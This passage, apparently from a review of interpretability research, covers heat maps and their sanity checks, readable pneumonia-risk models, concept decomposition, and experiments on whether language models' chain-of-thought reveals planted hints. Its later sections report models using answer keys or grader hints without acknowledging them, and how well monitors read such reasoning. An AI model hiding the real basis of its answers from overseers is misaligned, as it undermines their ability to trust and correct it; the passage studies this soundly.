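These models evidently used the X-ray as a cue to what the photograph contained. That makes some sense for guessing a diagnosis, since signs of the same disease occur together. It is a problem when a doctor wants a description of the photograph, because acne described as chickenpox looks like independent evidence for what the X-ray suggested. Banerjee and colleagues chose photographs that were easy to misread and did not give doctors the same test, so it is unclear how much better doctors would do.

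## Whether heat maps and readable models reveal a spurious cue

Removing or swapping an image tests for a cue that someone already suspects, but a developer whose model scores well may not know what to suspect. To help find such cues, researchers have proposed explaining a trained network's output, most often with heat maps, or using models simple enough to read in full. Both methods have exposed spurious cues that high scores had hidden, but both can miss them.

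### How a heat map is computed

Many heat maps start from the gradient. Let *S*(*x*) be a network's score for one class, such as "horse", and *x*<sub>i</sub> the brightness of pixel *i*. The gradient map gives each pixel the value

$$E_i(x)=\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A gradient heat map is computed by measuring, for each pixel, how fast the model's score would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. The map usually shows only the size of each value, not its sign.

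*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with a model that has two inputs, *f*(*x*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. Its gradient is (*w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>), so the map is the model's weights. In the earlier 80/95 example, the fitted rule was 1.39*c* + 2.94*s*, and its map would be (1.39, 2.94). The map gives the spurious cue *s* more than twice the value of the core feature *c*, which is a fair description because the rule's answer always follows *s*.

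A deep network's gradient differs from image to image and describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose a network's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a tag in the image brightens from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. If the tag's brightness is 0.9, making it slightly brighter or darker doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and a heat map of it omits the tag, even though the tag alone determined the score. Integrated gradients, the method from which DeGrave and colleagues' heat maps derive, avoids this by averaging the gradient between a single blank image and the real one, then multiplying the average by the change in brightness. The gradient for the tag is 2 until its brightness reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the average is 2 × (0.5/0.9). Multiplying this by 0.9 gives 1, the whole score.

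### The copyright tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used another method, layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the score and works backwards through the network. Each unit *j* has a relevance *R*<sub>j</sub>, which the method divides among the units *i* in the layer before it, in proportion to how much each contributed (*z*<sub>ij</sub>):

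$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

At the end, the values of all the pixels add up to the score.

They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that uses statistics of small image patches. The neural network was better overall, with a mean average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks the right images first) of 72.1% against 60.0%. On horses the two were almost level, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

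The heat maps helped explain this. On one photograph of a horse, the neural network's map marked the horse and rider, while the older classifier's map marked the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse photographs had such a tag. Nobody had noticed the tags in almost a decade, because people rarely look through a whole dataset.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer classified it as a horse, but the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier classified it as a horse. These edits are better evidence than the heat map because they changed only the tag.

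But the tag could not explain most of the classifier's success with horses, because four fifths of the horse photographs did not have one. Many of the untagged photographs came from riding competitions, and in those the classifier relied on the hurdles.

#### Grouping the maps

Inspecting thousands of heat maps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It shrinks the maps to the same size and groups similar ones, and a person then looks at a few examples from each group. For the older classifier's horse photographs, it produced four groups. The maps marked the horse and rider in one group, the hurdles in another, and the tag in the remaining two, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones.

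The method also found a spurious cue that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps of all 20 categories by hand. The neural network, which had ignored the horse tag, accepted only square images, so a program had filled the empty margins by repeating the pixels at the edge. In photographs of aeroplanes this usually produced a smooth blue strip of sky, which the network used to recognise aeroplanes. Changing how the program filled the margins strongly affected the network's output.

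Both of SpRAy's successes involved cues that stay in roughly the same place. It even put the same tag into two groups, probably because the shape of the photograph changed the tag's position. A cue that moves around or covers the whole image would be less likely to form a recognisable group.

### Maps of networks with random weights

A heat map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in 2018 by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal as the weights are replaced.

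Plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomised. So did maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer and produces a coarser picture. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it computes the gradient back through the network, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed this test.

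The researchers compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model. The two looked strikingly similar. A map that outlines a bird only shows that the bird has edges, though it may look like evidence that the network recognised the bird.

With integrated gradients, the signs of the pixel values soon became unrelated to the original ones, but the bird's outline was still visible after several layers had been randomised. The outline remained because the method multiplies the gradients by the image. If the image is a white digit on a black background, every background pixel gets zero whatever the weights are, so the digit appears in the map of any network.

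In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients still produced maps that clearly showed the digit, and an analyst could have mistaken these maps for explanations of a working model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome depends on the images used. In its tests, each image contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to leave out the other. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. A method that fails on photographs of single objects therefore doesn't necessarily ignore the model on all images, but its maps of those photographs shouldn't be trusted.

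Passing the 2018 test is also easy to overrate. The test shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights, and such maps could still mark regions the model doesn't use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to maps from a new image classifier. The maps changed when the weights became random, and the paper takes this as a sign that the marked regions are what the model really uses.

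### Planted cues and 200 users

A more direct test needs a network that relies on a cue the experimenters already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made such networks by adding a cue to every training image of one class. They used hand X-rays to estimate the stage of bone growth, knee X-rays to grade arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a slight background blur.

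To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to the class *j* that went with the cue, and counted how often the answer changed to *j*:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(f(x\text{ with cue})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big)$$

They counted a network as reliant if the score was above 0.85, and as clean if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

#### What the maps showed

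The researchers used a measure of visual similarity to compare maps. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. An ideal map for a network that relies on the cue would mark only the cue. The table gives the results for hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
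|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag visible: reliant network and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag visible: clean network and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur present: reliant network and ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| No tag in image: reliant and clean networks | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

In the first row, the favourable case, the network relies on tags and the maps usually mark the tag in an image that has one. But the second row shows that the maps also tended to mark the tag when the network ignored it. For dog breeds, the clean network's gradient map was slightly closer to the ideal (0.76) than the reliant network's (0.71). Guided backpropagation was the best at marking the tag in reliant networks but also the most likely to mark it in clean ones, as expected of a method that behaves like an edge detector.

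The blur defeated all four methods, although adding it changed more than 85% of the reliant networks' answers.

The last row concerns a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not warn this user. Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because three of the four methods gave maps that were only weakly similar for the reliant and clean networks. But this difference might not help the user, because two networks trained separately can have different maps for many reasons, and a user normally has no clean network for comparison.

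*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply published the same year, argues that some explanations may be effective at revealing unknown spurious cues. It proposes a common way to score how well different kinds of explanation do this.

#### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't produce a map. The first, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), starts from a set of images that share a concept, such as a hospital tag. A simple classifier finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates these images from others, and TCAV measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for a class. When the researchers tested for the spurious cues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only for legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores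 of reliant and clean networks did not differ significantly.

The second kind ranks the training images by their estimated influence on the prediction for a new image. When the new image had the cue, more of the top-ranked training images had it too, even when the cue was the blur. But the user has to start with an image that contains the cue and then notice what the top-ranked images share. A common check of such rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the right class. The networks that relied on the cue did better on this check, so anyone who used it as a sign of quality would have gained confidence in the wrong model.

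#### The human study

In the last test, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some of the participants were told about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Reliant model, not told | Reliant model, told |
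|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None, predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The median answer amounted to a rejection only when people knew about the cues and saw a concept score for the relevant one. Knowing about the cues did not help people who saw only the predictions, who still gave a 4 to the model that relied on a cue.

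Still, people who had not been told about the spurious cue rated the model that relied on it a point lower than the clean model when they saw a heat map or concept scores. These explanations seem to have made them hesitate, although a score of 3 would not have kept the model out of use. Influential training images lowered the ratings of both models equally, so they did not help people tell the models apart.

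### Why a map shows where and not what

Even a faithful heat map only gives a value to each place in the image, and the same place can contain several features. Better methods of computing the map will not remove this limit.

Two models can rely on different features of an X-ray and still produce the same heat map. For two neighbouring pixels with brightness *a* and *b*, one model might respond to their overall brightness, *a* + *b*, which might depend on the X-ray machine. Another might respond to the difference, *a* − *b*, which might be the edge of a tumour. The gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and because a heat map usually shows only the size of the values, the two maps are identical. Showing the signs would distinguish these two models, but on a real X-ray a person would have to recognise a texture or a change in contrast from the signs of thousands of pixels.

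This is why a heat map that highlights only the lungs cannot rule out the contrast and sharpness cues described earlier. A map is most useful when the cue is in a separate part of the image that should not affect the answer, like the corner with the horse tag. When the map marks the right organ, it may reassure a doctor without good reason.

### Models that people can read

If explanations of a network are unreliable, another option is to use a model that needs none. The best-known argument for this comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

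Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another team member's system, which learned readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

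Using the model to decide which patients to send home would have removed the care that made the rule true. As with the brake light, a held-out test set could not have revealed the problem.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected that, for example by retraining without the asthma variable, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women might also have received extra care, and a network could have learned, unnoticed, to send them home. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk but had a single weight for asthma that they could find and change.

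#### A readable model with competitive accuracy

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more flexible kind of readable model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{death})}{1-P(\text{death})}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Each *f*<sub>j</sub> can be any curve, and a person can look at its graph. The age curve, for example, is about −0.25 for patients under 50 and 0.35 for those over 85. Apart from interactions with other variables, being over 85 rather than under 50 therefore multiplies the odds of dying by *e*<sup>0.60</sup>, or about 1.8. Each *f*<sub>ij</sub> covers a pair of variables and appears as a coloured grid.

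The readable model used 46 variables from 14,199 patients and had 56 terms. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a standard method that is much harder to read. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model roughly matched them.

It also learned that asthma lowers risk, and its graphs revealed other suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower risk too, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. The risk was flat for heart rates between 40 and 120 because staff had entered normal rates as zero, which left no recorded rates in that range.

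An expert can delete a faulty term or redraw its curve. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes software for such edits, removes the effect of asthma and calls this edit conservative, since asthma should arguably raise the risk. It also smooths a sudden rise in risk around age 86, but notes that finding the true effect of age would require further causal experiments and analysis.

#### The limits of reading

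The asthma graph shows what the model computes, but readers need to know that asthma is dangerous for pneumonia patients to see a problem in it, and how hospitals treat these patients to explain it. The chest pain graph is harder to judge, and Caruana and colleagues say it needs further investigation.

A term's meaning also depends on the other variables in the model. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), adding a variable highly correlated with asthma and retraining would probably reverse the asthma term, so that asthma by itself raised the predicted risk. A reader could see correctly from either version how it calculates risk.

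In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. An explanation that matched a network on every input would be equivalent to the network, so a simpler one must be wrong for some inputs, and the user doesn't know which. She also argued that readable models are often about as accurate as unreadable ones when the data consist of meaningful variables, as they did in the pneumonia project.

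That condition is the main obstacle for images. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* likewise limits its claim about accuracy to problems with a moderate number of meaningful variables. An X-ray of 299 by 299 pixels has 89,401 brightness values. The same pixel may show a rib in one patient and a lung in another, so a graph of risk against one pixel's brightness would be meaningless. The pneumonia data did include findings from chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs and lung collapse, but somebody had already read these from the images, and the model received them as named variables.

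A network could supply such findings, and some researchers have built models that first predict named concepts from an image and then combine them in a readable way. The first step is still a network, though, and it could identify a collapsed lung by the chest drain.

### Looking for named concepts inside a network

Other methods leave the network as it is and look for named concepts in its internal activity. The usual tool is a probe, a model trained to predict a concept, such as the patient's sex, from the activity of one layer. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong test of whether the network uses a concept. If most of the melanoma photographs in a test collection show the rim of a microscope lens, a probe can predict the lens from any layer that represents melanoma, even if the network has never used the lens.

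Their method considers all the concepts at once, together with the correct answer. It first finds the combinations of concepts that vary most closely with the layer's activity. It then divides the variance in that activity among the concepts, beginning with the one that contributes most to each combination. A weaker concept gets credit only for what the stronger ones have not already explained. The shares, plus an unexplained remainder, add up to one:

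$$\sum_k \text{Imp}(c_k)+\text{unexplained share}=1$$

To test ICON, Rane and colleagues added an artificial microscope rim to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma photographs in a training set and trained ten networks. As the networks relied more on the rim, its share of the total importance of the named concepts and classes at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. They then examined the network trained without the rim, using test sets in which the rim was increasingly correlated with melanoma. ICON assigned the rim less than 1% in the last two layers on every test set, while a probe assigned it up to 12%.

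#### Binge drinking and brain age

The researchers then applied ICON to networks whose cues they did not know. One network used brain scans to classify middle-aged and older people as binge drinkers or not. Its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, and the drinking label explained almost nothing more.

A rough calculation supports this. The correlation between sex and binge drinking was about 0.23, so if both groups are about equally large, a rule based only on sex would be right about 61% of the time. The network was no more accurate than that rule.

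Rane and colleagues retrained the network on a subset of people chosen so that sex no longer predicted drinking, and its accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports the finding, although some of the drop could come from having less training data.

The other network estimated people's age from brain scans with an average error of 2.9 years. A probe gave high scores to employment status, sex and household income, which would be worrying in a measure of brain ageing. ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to age and less than 1% to the other named concepts. Two more tests found no significant sign that the network used employment, sex or income beyond what age explained, although only one of them could be run for employment.

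#### What these methods miss

ICON can consider only the concepts that somebody has listed and labelled. If much of the output's variance remains unexplained, a concept may be missing, but the result doesn't show which one. The network may also represent a listed concept in a way that a linear method cannot detect. In the brain-age network, about 22% of the variance remained unexplained, so the network could be using a cue that nobody listed.

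Giving shared variance to the strongest concept reduces false alarms, but it can also hide a weaker cue that the network uses. If a cue matches the label in every image, as it did in some of the COVID-19 collections, no way of dividing the variance can separate the two without images in which they differ.

*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) examines individual units instead of whole layers. Its neuron spurious score measures how much a unit depends on spurious features. The paper finds that networks keep these features partly separate from the others, and that the degree of separation varies by type of network. Where the separation is incomplete, switching off the units with high scores would probably remove some useful information and leave some of the cue. A person still has to decide which features are spurious.

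### Checking an explanation with an intervention

All these explanations come from observing a model, so they can suggest a cue without showing that the model's answers depend on it. Rane and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method and recommend checking its findings with targeted tests. The most direct check is to change only the suspected cue and see whether the answer changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with the horse tag and the blue margins.

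Editing a cue requires a control, such as DeGrave and colleagues' random patches, because pasting anything into an image may affect the network's output. If a cue can't be edited cleanly, as with a person's sex in a brain scan, researchers can retrain on balanced data. This is a weaker test because it shows what a new network learns without the cue, not how the original network works.

The spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues needs no heat map once somebody has named a cue that can be edited, and it detected the blur that the maps missed. Explanations are therefore most useful earlier, for suggesting what to edit, and a clean-looking map is no reason to skip the test.

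The asthma rule needed a different check, because the doctors had to know whether patients with asthma would still be at low risk if the hospital sent them home. Changing "asthma" to "no asthma" in a patient's record would only have shown that the model used the variable, which the doctors could already see by reading the model. Withholding care to find out would have been unethical, so they had to rely on what they knew about how the hospital treated patients with asthma.

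## Whether a model's own words reveal the cue it used

With a heat map, a person has to work out what is in the marked region. A language model can instead state its reasons in words, and many models now write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning could reveal a cue that nobody had thought to test for, if the stated reasons are the ones that determined the answer.

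### Why an explanation can be convincing and wrong

An explanation is another output that training adjusts to improve a score. Suppose each training example consists of an input *x*, a written explanation *e* and an answer *y*. Under the log loss, the loss on that example is

$$-\log p(e\mid x)\;-\;\log p(y\mid x,e)$$

The first term falls as the model's text comes to resemble the explanations in the training data, and the second falls as its answers improve. Neither term measures whether *e* describes how the model arrives at *y*.

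A driving model's training data might show a driver braking, with a note that the car is slowing down for a pedestrian. The model can learn to write this note whenever a pedestrian is visible, and to brake whenever the car is already slowing down. Both habits lower the loss, and the model ends up giving a sensible explanation for a decision that depended on the car's speed. Reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely, doesn't correct this if the reward depends only on the final answer.

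An explanation is faithful if the cue it states is the operative cue, meaning the one that determined the answer. Researchers usually test this in four steps:

1. They give the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a cue added, such as a note that an expert favours a particular wrong answer.
3. They select the cases in which the answer changed to the one the cue favours.
4. They count how often the explanation in those cases mentions the cue.

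Adding the cue is an intervention, like adding the copyright tag to the picture of a sports car, so the researchers have good evidence of which cue the model used before they read its explanation.

### Driving models that learned to explain accidents

Some developers hope to reduce causal confusion in driving models with counterfactual reasoning, in which the model considers what would have happened if something had been different. For example, it might write that there would have been no crash if a van had not pulled out. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) tested what this reasoning adds.

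They fine-tuned two versions of each of five vision-language models on accident videos. Both versions learned to report whether there was an accident and whether the car carrying the camera was involved, describe the scene, and then choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping the same speed. Only one version learned to write a counterfactual explanation before choosing. Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed most, and its shares of correct answers were as follows.

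| Correct answer | Without counterfactual reasoning | With it |
|---|---|---|
| There was an accident | 60.9% | 75.6% |
| There was no accident | 49.4% | 32.6% |
| Stop | 21.7% | 45.7% |
| Slow down | 38.2% | 36.7% |
| Keep speed | 59.3% | 45.1% |

The version with counterfactual reasoning detected more accidents but also reported more that had not happened. Its average accuracy over the two kinds of video was 54%, compared with 55% without the reasoning. This average changed by half a point or less in three of the other models and rose by about four points in InternVL2-2B. Most of the models therefore became more likely to report danger but no better at recognising it.

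The shift persisted after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-VL-3B then got 41.9% of the "stop" cases right with counterfactual reasoning and 17.9% without. Oh and Lee take this as a sign that the shift is not just an artefact of fine-tuning. But the training method penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, so we would expect some of the shift to persist.

They then checked whether the explanations had made the models attend to the causes of accidents. They used a heat-map method to mark the image regions that influenced each model's words. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B's decisions, the overlap between these regions and the object that caused the accident was 19.8% without counterfactual reasoning and 19.9% with it.

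Because of the known weaknesses of heat maps, a masking test gives better evidence. In frames from before each collision, Oh and Lee hid the object that would cause it, an irrelevant object or a patch of background. People mostly changed their decisions when the cause was hidden. Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decisions about equally often in every case:

| Hidden | Without counterfactual reasoning | With it |
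|---|---|---|
| Cause of the accident | 45.7% | 52.4% |
| Irrelevant object | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| Background | 45.8% | 51.9% |

The version without counterfactual reasoning was just as unselective, so learning to write about causes neither caused this fault nor fixed it. Hiding only background changed about half of the decisions, which suggests that they were already unstable. This instability would make a weak response to the real cause hard to detect.

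Oh and Lee conclude that counterfactual reasoning works as a linguistic shortcut, but it isn't clear which words would make the model stop or slow down. On accident-free videos, Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly chose to do so 25% of the time without counterfactual reasoning and 69% of the time with it. Adding text about a hazard raised the rate from 69% to 72%, while harmless text raised it to 79%. If the model had learned to brake at words about danger, the hazard text should have had the larger effect.

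The same caution appeared in ordinary driving. The human driver moved at least half a metre sideways in 33% of 5,119 recorded scenes. A model trained without counterfactual reasoning planned such a movement in 6.6% of the scenes, and one trained with it did so in 1.9%. Most of nuScenes is straight driving, so a planner that rarely turns can still get a low average error there. This may explain some of the benefits that earlier work reported.

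The models in the accident tests had only about one to seven billion weights and chose from only three actions, so larger models might use their explanations better. Oh and Lee also did not compare the cause stated in each explanation with the cue the model used for that decision. Experiments on language models make this comparison more directly, because the researchers plant the cue themselves.

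### Hints in exam questions

Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test in 2023, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). They added biasing features to prompts, such as a positional pattern in the example answers or an answer attributed to an authority. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their step-by-step explanations.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

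Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size did not explain the differences.

The result depended on the kind of hint and the judge used. Young's other method first searched the text for telltale words, then passed unclear cases to three language models.

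| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

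The professor row shows why the judges disagree. The word search accepts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A text can mention the professor in passing and then argue for the same answer on other grounds.

Models acknowledged the hints about graders and stolen answer keys most often. Young describes a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Both results would make sense if the reasoning text follows the way people usually explain things, since people tend to remark on something improper or misleading but rarely credit a hint that helped.

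DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young used more explicit hints and a different judging method, and the model may have been updated, so the higher rate is not evidence that models have improved.

The best comparison of more recent commercial models is in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and four Gemini models, each on 60 science questions that it could usually answer. They added a metadata tag that gave a wrong answer and counted how often a model chose that answer without acknowledging the tag. They then subtracted how often it chose the same answer without the tag. The result was positive for every model, from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. Unacknowledged use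 of hints therefore remains a problem in models from 2026, and the newer commercial models are not consistently better than open ones.

How often a model follows hints poorly predicts how often it conceals them. Gemini 3 Flash followed the simple hint more often than any other model but ranked in the middle for concealment. GPT-5.5 followed the hint only moderately often but concealed it most often.

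Most users also see less than these researchers did, and someone who reads only the final answer could miss a cue that appears in the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 93% of cases and never in its final answers.

### Cues that nobody labelled as hints

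An answer key in the prompt is an unusually conspicuous cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) instead used signs of the user's opinions. In one scenario, the user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also receives either a summary of the user's politics or raw material, such as emails, from which it could infer them. This information appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, where software fetches it during the task.

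In all 15 open-weight models, the reasoning was less likely to mention a decision to tailor the answer when the model had to infer the user's preference, and also when the information came from a tool. The share of answers that matched the user's preference without any such mention was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages.

Some of those answers may have matched the cue by chance. The cues favoured each side of a question equally often, and between 43% and 58% of answers took the favoured side, so an answer that ignored the cue could easily have agreed with it. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only questions on which the model took no firm position without a cue. They did not require the answer to switch sides, whereas the exam experiments do.

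Telling the models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and tools in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, it did so mainly because more tailoring went unrecorded when the cue was in the user's message.

The reasoning also barely helped a monitor, a second model that reads the transcript and looks for tailoring. GPT-5.6-Luna had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73 with the reasoning and at most 0.02 lower without it, because the answers contained most of the useful evidence.

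*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of a model's behaviour with counterfactual experiments on real prompts, and its results are more encouraging. Evaluation from the transcript alone had an AUC of 0.87 when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning and 0.81 when it did not. The visible reasoning plausibly helped, according to the paper.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for cues that models' explanations leave out. They used language models to suggest features that might affect decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Their program then tested whether each feature changed the decisions and whether the reasoning cited it as a justification. In seven models, it found unmentioned effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing, as well as known biases involving gender, race and religion. Omissions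 therefore extend beyond artificial hints in contrived exam questions. The method can miss any feature that the language models fail to suggest.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

An explanation could leave out a cue simply because the explanation is short. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments confuse this incompleteness with unfaithfulness. A network's computation involves many interacting parts, so no readable paragraph could list everything that affected the answer.

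The researchers sampled many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* explanations mentioned the hint. For Gemma-3-4b and the hint about a professor, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 explanations. For the other two small models it stayed below 50%, and for less conspicuous hints, sampling more explanations made little difference.

Even the 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model mentions the hint with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts is

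$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

This reaches 89% when *p* is only 13%. A person who reads one explanation would then miss the hint 87% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is about cause and effect. They wanted to know whether an explanation that leaves out the hint nevertheless passes on some of its influence. Let *c* be the explanation a model writes for a question *x*, and *c*<sub>h</sub> the one it writes when the question includes the hint. They attached *c*<sub>h</sub> to the question *without* the hint and measured the change in the probability of the hinted answer:

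$$\text{indirect effect}=\mathbb{E}\big[p(\text{hinted answer}\mid x,c_h)-p(\text{hinted answer}\mid x,c)\big]$$

With the professor hint, this effect differed significantly from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the explanations influenced the answers.

A model's written reasoning can influence its answer without revealing where that influence came from. If a professor's opinion in the prompt leads a model to write a one-sided argument about chemistry, the argument may well push the model towards the professor's answer. A reader would conclude that the chemistry determined the answer and would not know to remove the professor's opinion from the prompt. This omission matters to anyone looking for a spurious cue, whether they call the reasoning unfaithful or incomplete.

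### When the answer needs the text

A model's written reasoning is harder to separate from its real computation when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this dependence early on by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) recounts that, in one family of models, answers depended more on the written reasoning as models grew to 13 billion weights, and less beyond that size. The larger models may depend on it less because they can answer more of the questions without writing anything down.

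In 2025, Emmons and colleagues used this to argue for monitoring. If following a cue takes several steps that a model cannot do internally, the model has to write them out, where a monitor can see them. Dhoot and colleagues tested the argument by replacing the simple answer tag with a calculation. One hint is (X + D) mod 4, where X is 23, D is 3 and the answer letters are numbered from A = 0. The sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to option C.

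With these complex hints, most models followed the hint without acknowledging it less often, at a rate close to the level without a hint. GPT-5.5's excess over that level dropped from 38 percentage points to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the hints, but almost always showed the calculation in its reasoning.

This supports Emmons and colleagues, but Dhoot and colleagues cannot tell whether a model ignored a complex hint because it could not work the hint out or because writing out the steps made it less likely to use the answer. They also counted a visible calculation as acknowledging a complex hint, whereas for simple hints the text had to refer to the answer that the tag supplied. A monitor would need to recognise the calculation as a sign that something was wrong.

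Models also differ in how much they need to write to decode a hint. Dhoot and colleagues compared models' accuracy at decoding hints with and without written reasoning. For hints based on multiplying large numbers, written reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. A cue that one model has to work out in writing may therefore not appear in another model's written reasoning.

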